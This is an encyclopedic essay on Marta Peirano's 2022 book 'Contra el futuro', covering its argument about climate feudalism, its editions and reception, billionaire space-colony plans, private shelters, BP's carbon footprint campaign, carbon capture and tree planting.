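# Marta Peirano's "Contra el futuro": climate feudalism, technological escape and citizen resistance

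## The book, its author and its reception

*Contra el futuro* ("Against the Future", 2022) is a short essay in Spanish by the journalist Marta Peirano about the politics of climate change. Its subtitle translates as "citizen resistance in the face of climate feudalism". Peirano argues that the climate crisis is a political problem, that technology billionaires are selling futures that would protect only a few people, and that neighbours who organise themselves with scientific knowledge can do more than grand machines. Her earlier work was on surveillance and digital privacy, and in this essay she remains suspicious of large companies and still favours tools that communities run themselves.

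Peirano, born in Madrid in 1975, is a columnist for *El País*. According to *Marta Peirano*, a profile by the Ljubljana art institute Aksioma, she has also been assistant editor of eldiario.es and a member of the cyberdefence working group at CESEDEN, Spain's centre for national defence studies. Her book *El enemigo conoce el sistema* ("The Enemy Knows the System", 2019) is about the companies that own the internet's infrastructure and what they use it for. About three months after it came out, when it was already in its sixth edition, Taube and Woznicki asked her in *Tackling Climate Change With Communal Technologies* about the heat that data centres produce. She answered that people present this as a technical problem, but it is not one. She said the data industry had built the cloud for its own ends and was extending it "with the purpose of managing humans during that crisis". She wanted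 tools with the opposite goal, and she wanted them to be local because the people who share an emergency are neighbours.

Peirano's account of how she came to write *Contra el futuro* contains a good part of the book's argument. In a June 2022 interview with Pallarés (2022) for the Spanish publication *La Marea-Climática*, she explained that her 2019 book was about technologies for managing people and that she had planned to follow it with one about technologies for managing the climate. While writing, she said, she realised that such technologies already exist and that nobody uses them.

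### The 2021 conversations

A series of online talks came between the two books. In *(re)programming*, marcela (2021) announced on the mailing list nettime that Aksioma would stream eight conversations from 15 February 2021, with Peirano as curator and host. They would cover subjects from energy and infrastructure to community and AI. In her signed statement for the series, also in *(re)programming*, Peirano wrote that some of the solutions might be technical but "most of the obstacles are not". She accused multinationals and foreign governments of using powerful tools to manage people when those tools could help people manage the climate emergency. She argued that stories of apocalypse and space colonies distract from the duller and more urgent work of managing resources.

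Her first guest was Kim Stanley Robinson, the American science fiction writer whose novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) begins with a heat wave that kills 20 million people in India. *What Does it Take to Change the Future?*, the edited transcript of their conversation, covers several ideas that turn up again a year later. Peirano calls the flood "our favourite metaphor for every catastrophe" and mocks the hope that one technology, and one Elon Musk of the day, will rescue everybody at the last minute. She scorns billionaires' bunkers and worries that the dream of moving to a "Planet B" leaves the public open to opportunists. She also says that money is only an agreement, so an economic crisis should be easier to solve than a pandemic. She made the same point about the climate to Pallarés, saying that people talk of having no money to save the world as though money ran out like water.

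To support the claim that money is no constraint, Robinson proposed that central banks create more of it, as they had after the crash of 2008 and again at the start of the pandemic, and spend it first on cutting emissions. He added that the earlier rounds had caused no inflation. Prices in Europe and the United States then rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, for reasons economists still argue over, so the claim needs more defence than either of them gave it.

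Robinson differed from Peirano, his host, on two matters. He thinks billionaires should not exist, but he credited Musk with "decarbonizing the planet faster than any other billionaire" and called Musk's quirks irrelevant compared with how the economy is organised. The second, deeper difference was over local action. When an audience member asked how the local relates to the global, Robinson replied that a citizen can really only act in a neighbourhood or a watershed, and that without change from the top the existing system absorbs such efforts: "they cope, but they don't transform". He had some hope for action at a middle level, citing agreements between American cities, home to about 100 million people, to burn less carbon. His point about local efforts is a serious one for Peirano, whose next book would put so much weight on neighbours, but she moved on to the novel's many narrators without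 responding to it.

### Editions and dates

Booksellers and catalogues disagree about the book's publication date and length, but separating the editions resolves most of the disagreement. Debate, an imprint of Penguin Random House, had published it in Spain by 9 June 2022, when Pallarés's interview presented it as Peirano's latest book. In July, the literary site El Boomeran(g) posted the opening pages with links to ISBN 9788418619212. BookWyrm, a readers' catalogue, lists the same ISBN in its entry for *Contra el futuro* (2022), with 176 pages and a publication date of 14 December 2022. That date cannot be the date of first publication and may be that of a reprint or an error.

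The figure of 248 pages comes from a different edition, for readers of Spanish in the United States. An Australian bookseller lists Peirano's essay as a paperback due on 20 September 2022, with ISBN 9786073815369 and a bilingual title in Spanish and English. The 607 in the ISBN is the code for Mexico, and the same bilingual title heads the American catalogue page, Random House Books' *Contra el futuro*. The listings give no sign of added text, and a different page size or typeface could account for the extra 72 pages.

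### The argument

Peirano opens the essay with a chapter called "Mitos" ("Myths"), where she calls Noah's ark the oldest story in the book, in which a technology saves us from an environmental disaster. She quotes God's building instructions from Genesis, then goes back to the creation to trace its hierarchy. God makes man in his own image, woman comes second as an extension of Adam's body, and the animals come after both. Then Cain, a farmer who has inherited land, kills Abel, a landless shepherd whose wandering protects the settlement, and God drives Cain out of the community. Peirano observes that there are already two classes of men this early in the Bible, those inside the circle and those outside it. In later scripture, the division becomes a matter of nature, because Cain belonged to the devil all along. Writing in the voice of the insiders, she says there must be a reason why some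 people are outside the circle.

That reading sets up the book's politics, since an ark saves only those aboard. Its scholarship is loose, however. Peirano places the verse about Cain and the devil in the fourth Gospel, but it comes from the First Letter of John. She also gives the meaning of Abel as "he who was with God", when the Hebrew name ordinarily means "breath" or "vapour". More awkwardly, Noah invents nothing and follows a design that God gives him, which makes the ark a doubtful origin for faith in human ingenuity. Peirano then calls creation and shipwreck archetypes in the sense used by the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, meaning universal structures of the mind, older than language, that shape how people see the world as firmly as genes do. Jung's theory is contested, and the essay's argument doesn't depend on it, because it is plausible that people like stories of rescue by invention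 even without an inherited structure to explain why.

Penguin Random House's description gives the fullest short account of how the book's argument moves from the myth to the present. The publisher grants that the old story has so far come true, because humans have beaten wild beasts, storms and disease. But it says that the strategy that kept the species alive now pushes it to the edge of extinction, and that people feel so trapped that they think the outcome is inevitable. The description does not explain why a method that has always worked should fail this time. In the opening chapter, Peirano offers a psychological answer, a tale of trauma, narcissism and defence mechanisms that no longer serve their purpose and have turned into illnesses. Her answer to Pallarés was more practical. She said people imagine that carbon capture machines will work and that they can then go on consuming as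 before. In her view, the world desperately needs carbon capture, but it is still not the solution.

The talk of extinction is odd in a book that the publisher also advertises as a new "anti-apocalyptic tale". Robinson had warned Peirano against thinking this way. He told her that even if civilisation crashed and billions died, billions of others would still be alive and coping with the wreckage, and he thought it was too easy to be cynical and call that being clever. Her case does not depend on extinction, because if a rich minority can shelter from the damage, the species survives and the injustice remains.

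The book's central claim is that "this is not a technical problem", a sentence Peirano told Pallarés could have been its title. She means first that affordable remedies exist and politics blocks them. A shift to cleaner energy requires large, unpopular decisions, which politicians who live from one election to the next regard as political suicide. Her example is the yellow vests, the French protest movement that began in 2018 over fuel taxes. She argues that a government can take polluting cars off the road, but it then has to help people on the outskirts who cannot afford an electric one. She counts the fossil fuel and farming industries among the great powers of the age. She also proposes that people stop eating meat, which costs nothing, while experts look for expensive machinery.

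The publisher's description adds a second claim, that today's great technologies cannot help with the climate because their makers designed them to manage people during the crisis. Peirano told Taube and Woznicki much the same, so the claim is hers as well as the publisher's. It does not follow from the first claim, though, and she has not always put it so strongly. Her 2021 Aksioma statement was about tools that could help but that their owners misuse. LABoral, an art centre in Gijón, describes her as looking for ways to use the same structures to manage and soften the crisis. If the problem is misuse, the public needs control over existing systems, but if it is the design, the public needs new ones, which would take much longer.

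Pallarés sums up the book as arguing that companies are greedy and governments incompetent, so scientists and civil society must work together. Peirano would rather give local residents the means and information to find their own solutions than have a politician give them one. She said that some technologies can help, but that our neighbours, not technology, will save us. She considers the book's most radical proposal to be a "civil army" of citizens trained for climate work.

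Peirano's argument depends on brave governments as well as organised neighbours. Pallarés quotes a passage from the book that calls for leaders who will rouse the population for a decade of collective effort, with science as the only certainty and the future as the only reward. Asked whether Spain had any such leaders, Peirano found the question very difficult and named the mayor of Barcelona, then Ada Colau. Robinson's objection bears on how local organising connects to government, because sharing water sensibly on one street does not in itself change what an oil company is allowed to do.

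### Four terms

Climate feudalism is Peirano's own term. It appears in her subtitle, and the programme note for a later talk, Hay Festival's *Against climate feudalism* (2023), credits her with it. Neither the festival nor the publisher defines it, but it can be taken to mean an order in which a rich few control protection from climate damage and everyone else depends on them. This fits the future she told Pallarés she rejects, in which millionaires and their servants live in a gated community in the stratosphere, out of reach of billions of poor migrants, and rely on technology for everything. It also fits her earlier work, which Aksioma's note on the 2021 series describes as a discussion of "digital feudalism". The metaphor fits only partly, because a feudal lord needed his peasants and owed them some protection, whereas the rich in Peirano's picture need only the servants inside the gates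 and mostly want to get away from everybody else.

The term "disaster capitalism" comes from the Canadian writer Naomi Klein, who used it in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) for the practice of exploiting catastrophes to push through privatisation and open new markets. Penguin Random House names disaster capitalism and climate feudalism as the two things citizens must resist, but explains neither. Its English text mistranslates the first as "disastrous capitalism". Klein describes companies that make money from catastrophes, while Peirano describes the rich as feudal lords who sell or hoard shelter from them.

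Technological solutionism is the habit of treating political and social problems as technical ones that a product can fix. The critic Evgeny Morozov popularized the word in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), and Peirano's refusal to call the climate a technical problem belongs to the same line of criticism. The term "green capitalism" has no single author. Critics mostly use it for the view that markets and profitable products can solve the climate crisis without changing who owns things and who makes decisions. Peirano criticizes much the same view when she complains to Pallarés about people who wait for Jeff Bezos to propose a "totemic" capitalist solution. A person can hold either view without the other. A carbon tax is a market measure that requires no new technology, and a state could build carbon capture plants without seeking profit. Robinson, who calls himself an old leftist,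 admitted that some market mechanisms might be necessary.

### Reception

Searches in Spanish turn up interviews, festival programmes and booksellers' pages for *Contra el futuro*, but no signed reviews in the Spanish or Latin American press or in journals. Some reviews may exist in print or behind paywalls, but the openly available coverage is mostly publicity.

Three quotations on sale pages praise Peirano rather than the book, and none of them mentions the climate. Under the heading of praise for this book, Random House Books quotes Edward Snowden, who calls her one of the rare journalists who have really specialised in the intersection of technology and power. Snowden, who exposed the mass surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency, also wrote the foreword to an earlier book of hers. The same page quotes Manuel Ángel Méndez of *El Confidencial*, who calls her one of Spain's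 most respected voices on online privacy and security. Ebooks Depository's *Contra el futuro*, a listing for the electronic edition, quotes the journalist Mamen Mendizábal, who calls her an inciter to citizen resistance.

The festival invitations show that the book drew interest abroad, though they are weak evidence that Peirano's cases hold up. She discussed technology and the environment with Arturo Marcial Padrón Hernández in Querétaro, Mexico, at an event listed as Hay Festival's *Technological Sovereignty, Democracy and the Environment* (2022). A year later she spoke with Patricia Pinto in Arequipa, Peru, under the book's slogan, and Ramos (2023) interviewed her beforehand for the Peruvian newspaper *La República*.

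Pallarés asked the sharpest public question, in an otherwise friendly interview. Peirano had just recommended giving up meat, and Pallarés reminded her that the book cites the critic Fredric Jameson's remark that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. Peirano replied that in that case people should stop calling the climate crisis insoluble and admit that they do not think it worth solving, which she compared to declaring that one would rather die than give up bacon.

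## Space colonies and private refuges for the rich

Peirano's essay presents the space colony as the modern ark. Pallarés reports the book as arguing that Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX, and Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, are competing to be rid of humanity rather than to save it. In the interview, Peirano added that nobody is really selling a future on Mars. She described a gated community of millionaires and servants, meant to let the rich escape what they fear most, revolution and the guillotine.

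Her charge is that such settlements would exclude most people, that their backers want them as an escape, and that they could work as one. The first claim is well supported. The claim about motive has much weaker support, and the colonies would work very badly as an escape.

### What Bezos and Musk say

Bezos bases his case for space colonies on energy demand. In a May 2019 presentation in Washington, he said that humanity's energy use had historically grown by about 3% a year and that a finite planet cannot supply such growth for much longer. People would then have to ration energy, and their grandchildren would live worse than they did. His solution comes from the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who proposed in the 1970s that people live in huge rotating cylinders in space. Heavy industry would leave Earth, and the population could keep growing. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science journalist,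 writes in *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy* that Bezos has derided Musk's plans for Mars and talks instead of a trillion people in space.

Bezos is right that energy use on Earth cannot keep growing by 3% a year. At that rate, it would double about every 23 years and be about 369 times as large after 200 years (1.03^200). The world now uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), so it would then need about 7,400. To supply that, solar panels that convert a fifth of the light they receive would have to capture 37,000 terawatts of sunlight, but all the land on Earth receives less than 30,000.

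But his 3% growth rate is high. World energy use has grown by closer to 2% a year since 2000, and at that rate demand would multiply about 52 times in 200 years, not 369. Even in space, demand growing at 3% a year would exceed the Sun's entire output in a little over a thousand years, so the colonies would only postpone rationing. His timescale is also too long for the climate crisis, which requires deep cuts in emissions within a few decades.

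According to Becker, Musk wants a self-sufficient colony of a million people on Mars by 2050 as a backup for humanity in case of a catastrophe on Earth. SpaceX made the same case to investors in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale. *Elon Musk to get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the line "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs". A colony that could survive alone would preserve the species if an asteroid killed everyone on Earth, but it would not save the eight billion people who live here. Climate change is a different kind of threat, since even a badly overheated Earth would be far easier to live on than Mars.

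### Where the plans stand in late 2026

Nobody lives on the Moon, on Mars or in a colony of the kind Bezos describes. In February 2026 Musk prioritized the Moon over Mars, with an uncrewed lunar landing planned for March 2027, according to Hi-News.ru's *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (2026), a Russian article that cites the *Wall Street Journal*. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* notes that SpaceX's prospectus calls a lunar presence a "stepping stone" to Mars.

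Musk's dates for sending people into space remain ambitious. Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, reported in July that Musk hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. Musk admitted that the figure was rather outrageous, since only a dozen or so people have ever been there. The Chinese news site 钛媒体, in *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, reported that he also aimed to send the first supplies to the Moon and Mars by the end of 2026 and people to Mars within five years. A few weeks earlier, Gioino had given 2028 as SpaceX's earliest target for uncrewed cargo flights to Mars, and the prospectus set no date for a colony. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of SpaceX sending people to Mars by 2030 at under 20%.

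Starship, the rocket on which all this depends, first reached orbit in September 2026, on its 14th test, as CBS News reported in *SpaceX launches Starship on giant rocket's first flight to orbit* (2026). On 14 November SpaceX caught the returning upper stage in the arms of its launch tower after 14 orbits, though it lost the booster. Refuelling is the harder problem, according to Greenwood (2026) in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*. Starship cannot carry enough propellant to reach orbit and then go on to the Moon, so tankers must first fill a depot in orbit, and nobody has yet transferred fuel on that scale. A member of NASA's safety panel suggested one landing could take as many as 22 launches, while Musk expects six or eight. NASA is aiming for a crewed landing in 2028, after Artemis III, a test of the landers in Earth orbit due in 2027. Artemis III had no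 firm launch date when Wall (2026) described it in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*.

Blue Origin is in worse shape. Its New Glenn rocket exploded in 2026, and NASA looked for another rocket to launch the first of the company's Moon landers, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin's moon landers* (2026). Blue Origin promised to fly again by the end of the year, but repairs have been slow, and in November Washenko (2026) reported in *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* that the company would miss that date. Its closest planned project to Bezos's cylinders is Orbital Reef, a commercial station for about ten people.

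### Who could go, and would it save them?

Peirano's claim about exclusion holds for Mars even if Musk succeeds in settling a million people there, because they would be about one person in 8,000. *The Case for Staying on Earth*, in The Nation, gives a projected fare of $200,000, while *The Unbearable Hubris of Musk and the Billionaire Tech Bros* gives up to $10 billion a person. Both figures come from Musk, who in 2016 put the cost at about $10 billion a person with the methods of the time and said he hoped to lower it to $200,000, which most people still could not afford.

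Musk has said that people without money could borrow the fare and find plenty of work on Mars. He meant this as a way to open the colony to everyone, but it could also create the servants in Peirano's account. A summary published by UNAM, Mexico's national university, describes a colony where one company owns the buildings, the water and the air, and holds indebted settlers in bonded labour. This is speculation, since no such colony exists, but workers who depended on their employer for oxygen would find it hard to strike. The feudal metaphor fits this case better than it fits most of what Peirano describes.

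The plan fails as an escape even as Musk describes it. In 2016 he told a congress of astronauts and engineers that the first journey would carry a high risk of death and that candidates must be prepared to die. Those who survived would have to make their own air and water on a freezing planet. They would be out of reach of climate migrants, but they would need deliveries from Earth for decades, perhaps much longer, so a revolution or collapse that stopped the launches could kill them too.

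The motive is harder to establish, and the stated plans count against Peirano's view of it. Someone who wanted to be rid of humanity would have no obvious reason to want a colony of a million people, let alone a trillion. Musk also has a financial reason to build the colony. Gioino reports that SpaceX will grant him a billion shares if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars, provided he still works there. Those terms don't require him to move to Mars. Some of his newer plans hardly involve settlers. In August 2026 he told investors that robots would build factories on the Moon to make AI satellites, as Wall (2026) reported in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*.

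Becker is as hostile to these projects as Peirano, but he warns against treating them as a deliberate distraction. He thinks the billionaires believe in their futures, and he connects this belief with a wish for autocratic control. In a report by Harvard University (2025), he argued that men like Musk and Bezos piled up wealth because they need control to feel safe. He may be right, but this is a judgment about their character, and a sincere enthusiast might make much the same plans. Governments have also imagined space colonies. According to *La colonización espacial como síntoma*, an essay in the Spanish journal *Arbor*, NASA suggested in 2015 that humans could have colonies on Mars in the 2030s.

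Peirano's argument would be almost as strong without the claim about motive, because the public is already paying for part of the race, and people can judge whether that money is well spent without knowing what Musk secretly wants. NASA expects to spend more than $18 billion on its lunar lander programme by 2030, according to Greenwood.

### Shelters on Earth

The best-known evidence that rich people want to escape comes from Douglas Rushkoff, an American media theorist and the author of *Survival of the Richest* (2022). In 2017 he accepted a large fee to speak at a desert resort about the future of technology. He told WBUR, in *In 'Survival of the Richest,' author Douglas Rushkoff examines the escape plans* (2022), that he found five men around a table instead of an audience. They asked whether to bet on Bitcoin or Ethereum, and then whether Alaska or New Zealand was the better refuge. They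 spent most of the hour on how to keep control of their guards once their money was worthless.

Nobody else can check Rushkoff's story. He is not allowed to reveal the men's names, according to Blanco (2023), who interviewed him for a Spanish newspaper. The details also vary. Rushkoff said on the radio that the fee was a third of his annual teaching salary, but in his original essay he said it was about half his salary as a professor. He told WBUR that at least two of the five men were definitely billionaires and that he could not establish the wealth of the others, while Blanco describes all five as billionaires in the introduction to the interview. None of this suggests that he made the meeting up, but his story is at most evidence about five people, and neither Musk nor Bezos is known to have been one of them.

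The question about the guards matters more than the headcount because it points to a flaw in any private refuge. Rushkoff calls the billionaires' plan an "insulation equation", in which they try to make enough money to protect themselves from the damage they do by making it. Barbancho Benitez (2024) concludes in *Reseña de "La supervivencia de los más ricos"*, a review for an anthropology journal, that such people can never live apart from the world because they will always need somebody else to survive. Peirano's gated community has servants, so the revolution could start inside it.

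Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, obtained New Zealand citizenship in 2011 and later bought 193 hectares near Lake Wānaka, in the South Island. *The Unbearable Hubris of Musk and the Billionaire Tech Bros* calls his project there a "doomsday escape", with a spa, a theatre and a meditation lounge. The planning application was for a lodge with rooms for guests, which is compatible with a refuge but doesn't prove one. In 2022 the district council refused permission because of the damage to the landscape. The case supports Peirano's suspicion that the very rich look for refuges, but the council's refusal counts against the idea that they already rule like feudal lords.

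Rushkoff told Blanco about Oppidum, a Swiss firm that builds luxury underground apartments in Europe. But the market for private shelters looks small. El Cronista's *Elon Musk construye su arca de Noé* cites a consultancy's estimate that upper-middle-class Americans spent $137 million on personal disaster shelters in 2023, about a dollar for each American household. The true figure could be several times higher, but people buy bunkers much as they buy other insurance, and many presumably hope never to use them.

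### Science fiction as a sales pitch

The Argentine writer Michel Nieva offers a simpler explanation of the space plans than Peirano's. In *Ciencia ficción capitalista* ("Capitalist Science Fiction", 2024), he argues that Silicon Valley has borrowed from science fiction since the 1970s to make its products look like the future. He told Madrid (2025) that the genre's new version is a fantasy of how capitalism will survive once the world no longer exists. That fantasy is a response to the remark about the end of the world and the end of capitalism that Peirano also cites. One of his examples of this borrowing is the SpaceX spacesuit, whose designer had worked on Marvel characters and Daft Punk's helmets.

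Nieva shares Peirano's view that these futures are for the richest 1%. He adds that plans to make Mars habitable would take centuries and work by filling its atmosphere with greenhouse gases, which is how people ruined the planet they would be leaving. But he puts more weight on the appeal of the story than on a wish to flee. He says Musk's Mars attracts people because hardly anyone else offers them a utopia.

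SpaceX's prospectus fits this explanation well. Gioino found 63 mentions of Mars and a quotation from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov in it, and concluded that the company was selling a story alongside the stock. The filing also lists asteroid mining and energy production on the Moon and Mars as possible businesses, which the reporters Nishant and Saini judged far from feasible. A company can profit from such a story for years without moving anyone off the planet. Carbon capture can serve a similar purpose, because the promise of a future rescue makes it easier to keep present habits.

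Ferrera Cuesta (2025), however, in a review of Nieva's *Ciencia ficción capitalista*, reports that Musk's Mars plans drew on the Mars trilogy of Kim Stanley Robinson, the left-wing novelist whom Peirano chose as her first guest in 2021. Ferrera Cuesta admires Nieva's criticism but finds his alternatives poor. Nieva turns to the wisdom of the Yanomami people of the Amazon without explaining how it would work in crowded societies used to comfort, and so offers austerity against Musk's promise of abundance. Peirano is open to the same complaint when she asks people to give up meat, though a city could at least try her proposals next year.

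### The overpopulation argument

Peirano told Pallarés that the main premise of conquering the stars is that Earth has become too small for us. She found it odd that two men who compete to be the richest in the world and travel by private jet think there are too many people on Earth. She said there is room for everyone alive and everyone to come, but not for more Jeff Bezoses.

Peirano has misread Musk and Bezos on overpopulation. In 2022, Musk called population collapse from low birth rates a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming. Bezos wants more than a hundred times as many people as there are now, but he thinks Earth cannot support endless growth in energy use.

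Yet her point about inequality supports a better reply to Bezos than the one she made. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If that many people shared the 7,400 terawatts that Bezos's growth rate implies, each would use about 75 times as much energy as the average American does today. The shortage he predicts comes almost entirely from assuming that consumption per person keeps rising, rather than from population growth, and a society could decide that nobody needs that much energy.

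In the same part of the interview, Pallarés said the book describes hysterectomies on migrant women in detention centres as a mechanism of population control. Peirano agreed, called it savage and said it had been happening in the United States since 2018, as far as anyone knew. The allegation goes back to September 2020, when a nurse at the Irwin County Detention Center in Georgia reported that a gynaecologist was removing the wombs of large numbers of detained women. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was responsible for the detainees, replied that the centre had referred only two women for hysterectomies since 2018, which may be where Peirano's date comes from.

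A US Senate subcommittee published the findings of its inquiry in November 2022, five months after the interview. It found that women at Irwin appeared to have undergone excessive, invasive and often unnecessary gynaecological procedures, many without proper consent, but it did not substantiate the allegation of mass hysterectomies. The centre held about 4% of the women in ICE detention, but its gynaecologist performed more than 90% of some procedures, including contraceptive injections, across the whole system. The subcommittee blamed ICE for failing to vet and supervise him. Peirano was right that detained women had suffered serious abuse, but the inquiry found no programme of sterilisation or policy of controlling the migrant population.

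## Carbon footprints, carbon capture and tree planting

Peirano's criticism of green capitalism covers rockets as well as measures that companies and governments already offer the public. Talking to Pallarés, she objected to the carbon footprint, to faith in carbon capture machines and to mass tree planting. She proposed instead that people stop eating meat. That is hard to reconcile with her objection to the carbon footprint, which she dislikes for making consumers feel guilty.

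### BP and the carbon footprint

A carbon footprint is the total greenhouse gas emissions that a person, product or organisation causes. Peirano told Pallarés that the idea is a marketing campaign by the oil company BP and that shaming consumers is a very deliberate strategy. She said people who criticise BP or Amazon are told that they are just as selfish because they drive or fly too. She called this absurd, since people in the 21st century naturally use cars.

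William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel, not BP, created the measure, as the "ecological footprint", at the University of British Columbia in the early 1990s, according to Clayton in *Are You a Climate Culprit?* It compared what a person, a city or a country uses with what nature can regenerate, and carbon was only one part of it. The origin of the phrase "carbon footprint" is less clear. DeSmog, a website that tracks climate misinformation, credits BP's advertising agency, Ogilvy, with creating the concept in 2004. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the oil industry's publicity, said in WBUR's *How Big Oil helped push the idea of a carbon footprint* (2023) that BP seemingly coined the phrase, or at least introduced and popularised it. BP probably only popularised it, since Merriam-Webster dates the phrase to 1999.

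In 2000, BP's chief executive, John Browne, began a $200 million campaign to present the company as moving "beyond petroleum". Ogilvy then proposed a carbon footprint calculator for individuals, using data from BP's health, safety and environment department. BP's advertisement *What on earth is a carbon footprint?* (2004) told readers that "every person in the world has one" and gave laundry and the school run as examples. Peirano makes the same point when she jokes that only the dead have no carbon footprint, but she is arguing against accusing people, while BP was trying to draw them to its website. The advertisement also said BP was reducing its own footprint, but the company's target at the time covered its operations, not the far larger emissions from the fuel it sold.

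Clayton reports that Google searches for the phrase barely registered before the campaign and were sometimes near the top of Google's scale by 2008. However, Google's public data begin only in 2004, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) also got people talking about their emissions, so BP was not solely responsible for the rise.

Benjamin Franta, who studies climate litigation at Oxford, told Clayton that the campaign was a "micro truth in a macro lie". People do have footprints, but 108 fossil fuel and cement producers account for nearly 70% of global carbon emissions. These figures overlap because the producers' share consists mostly of fuel that their customers burn. A litre of BP petrol counts towards both the driver's footprint and BP's total. But BP can decide what to invest in, while a driver in a suburb without buses has little choice about driving. Congressional staff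 found that only 2.3% of BP's capital spending between 2010 and 2018 went to low-carbon investments.

The evidence that BP set out to shame its critics is weaker. A former account executive on the campaign remembered its aim as getting people to talk about how BP was confronting climate change. BP told Clayton that it had no documents or staff that could explain the decision. Wackernagel was shocked by what BP did with his research, and thought the company had exploited a weakness environmentalists already had, which he called "individualist moralism".

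The effect Peirano describes is real, whatever BP intended. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested something close to it in survey experiments with Americans. In 2016 they reported that people found a climate researcher less credible after learning that the researcher's carbon footprint was large. In 2019 they found that people were also less supportive of the policies such a researcher recommended.

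### Carbon capture

Carbon capture, which Peirano considers necessary but not a solution, can take carbon dioxide from exhaust or from ordinary air. A power station or cement works can pass its exhaust through a liquid that binds carbon dioxide, then heat the liquid to release the gas, compress it and pump it underground. This prevents new emissions but doesn't remove carbon dioxide already in the air. Direct air capture can do that, using fans and filters in a similar process. It is much harder, because carbon dioxide makes up more than 10% of the exhaust from a coal plant but only about 0.04% of the air, so the machines must handle a few hundred times as much gas for each tonne of carbon dioxide they capture.

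Direct air capture removed about 1,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026). People emitted 42.8 billion tonnes that year, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), so direct air capture offset about one second of emissions. All the newer removal methods together, mostly biochar (a form of charcoal) and capture at ethanol plants, removed about 2 million tonnes, or about 25 minutes of emissions. New and regrowing forests remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, or nearly 19 days of emissions. Capture from exhaust and other industrial sources has a capacity of roughly 50 million tonnes a year, and oil companies use much of that gas to push more oil out of old wells.

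The newer methods are growing, but much more slowly than companies promised. Company plans in 2022 implied removals of over 11 million tonnes a year by 2025, more than five times the amount achieved. Smith and colleagues also revised their earlier figure for direct air capture. They had assumed that Orca, a plant in Iceland, ran at its full capacity of 4,000 tonnes in 2023, but registry data later showed that it had captured far less.

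Direct air capture now costs $400 to $2,500 a tonne, according to a review cited in *Costs and potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026). At $400, removing this year's emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes would cost about $17 trillion, roughly a seventh of the world's economic output. The price might fall to $100 to $600 if the industry grew to remove a billion tonnes a year. Underground storage is also limited. Fuss and colleagues estimate that there is usable space for perhaps 1,000 billion tonnes, which present emissions would fill in about 23 years.

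Peirano's position is therefore close to that of the specialists. Some removal is necessary as long as any emissions continue, and the most ambitious scenarios in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden et al., 2026) require about four times as much by 2050 as the world manages today. But in affordable scenarios that meet the Paris climate goals, at least 80% of the progress to net zero comes from cutting emissions. The report also supports a point about power that Peirano did not make to Pallarés. Microsoft has bought 82% of the credits for the newer kinds of removal, so a young industry that the whole world may need depends on one technology company's purchases.

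Her example of a problem the machines leave unsolved is a poor one. She told Pallarés that global warming is only the most visible issue and that ocean acidification is the fundamental one. The sea absorbs about 27% of the carbon dioxide people emit. The gas reacts with water to form an acid, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells. Keeping carbon dioxide out of the air therefore slows acidification, and removing enough of it would make the surface of the sea less acidic again. Her remark would be correct about solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, because it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air.

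Peirano could have made a better argument from timing. Sabine Mathesius and colleagues modelled very large removals of carbon dioxide in 2015 and found that, after a long period of high emissions, the deep ocean would stay altered for centuries. As carbon dioxide in the air fell, the sea would also release some of what it had absorbed, and the machines would have to remove that too. Cutting emissions now avoids both problems, so acidification is a strong reason not to rely on removing carbon dioxide later.

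### Tree planting

Peirano told Pallarés that mass tree planting is greenwashing, usually by whichever politician is in office. She said the trees tend to be non-native, use up water and ruin the ecosystem, and that they usually die anyway.

Businessmen promote these campaigns too. Insper's *Vale a pena plantar 1 trilhão de árvores* (2023) recounts that in 2020 Marc Benioff, co-founder of the software company Salesforce, announced at Davos that he would work with the US government to plant a trillion trees. Bill Gates later ridiculed the idea that trees could solve climate change, asking whether we were people of science or idiots.

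Northern China offers the best support for Peirano's complaint. The government began planting a vast belt of trees there in 1978 to hold back the desert. Shixiong Cao and colleagues estimated in 2011 that only 15% of the trees planted in the country's dry north had survived. On the Loess Plateau, planters relied heavily on black locust, a North American species that draws water from deep in the soil. In 2016 Xiaoming Feng and colleagues found that new vegetation on the plateau was close to competing with people for water.

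But the Chinese government's own review of the programme's first 40 years reported that forest cover in the region had risen from about 5% to 13.6%. According to Smith and colleagues, China also removes more carbon dioxide through new forests than any other country and accounts for most of the world's increase since 2000. A planting programme can lose most of its saplings in dry places and still store a lot of carbon elsewhere.

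Peirano's claim that the trees usually die is too strong. Lindsay Banin and colleagues collected results from 176 restoration sites in tropical and subtropical Asia and reported in 2023 that an average of 44% of saplings had died after five years, though results varied enormously between sites. Her point about water has firmer support. Kathleen Farley and colleagues found in 2005 that turning grassland into eucalyptus plantations cut runoff by an average of 75%, compared with 40% for pines.

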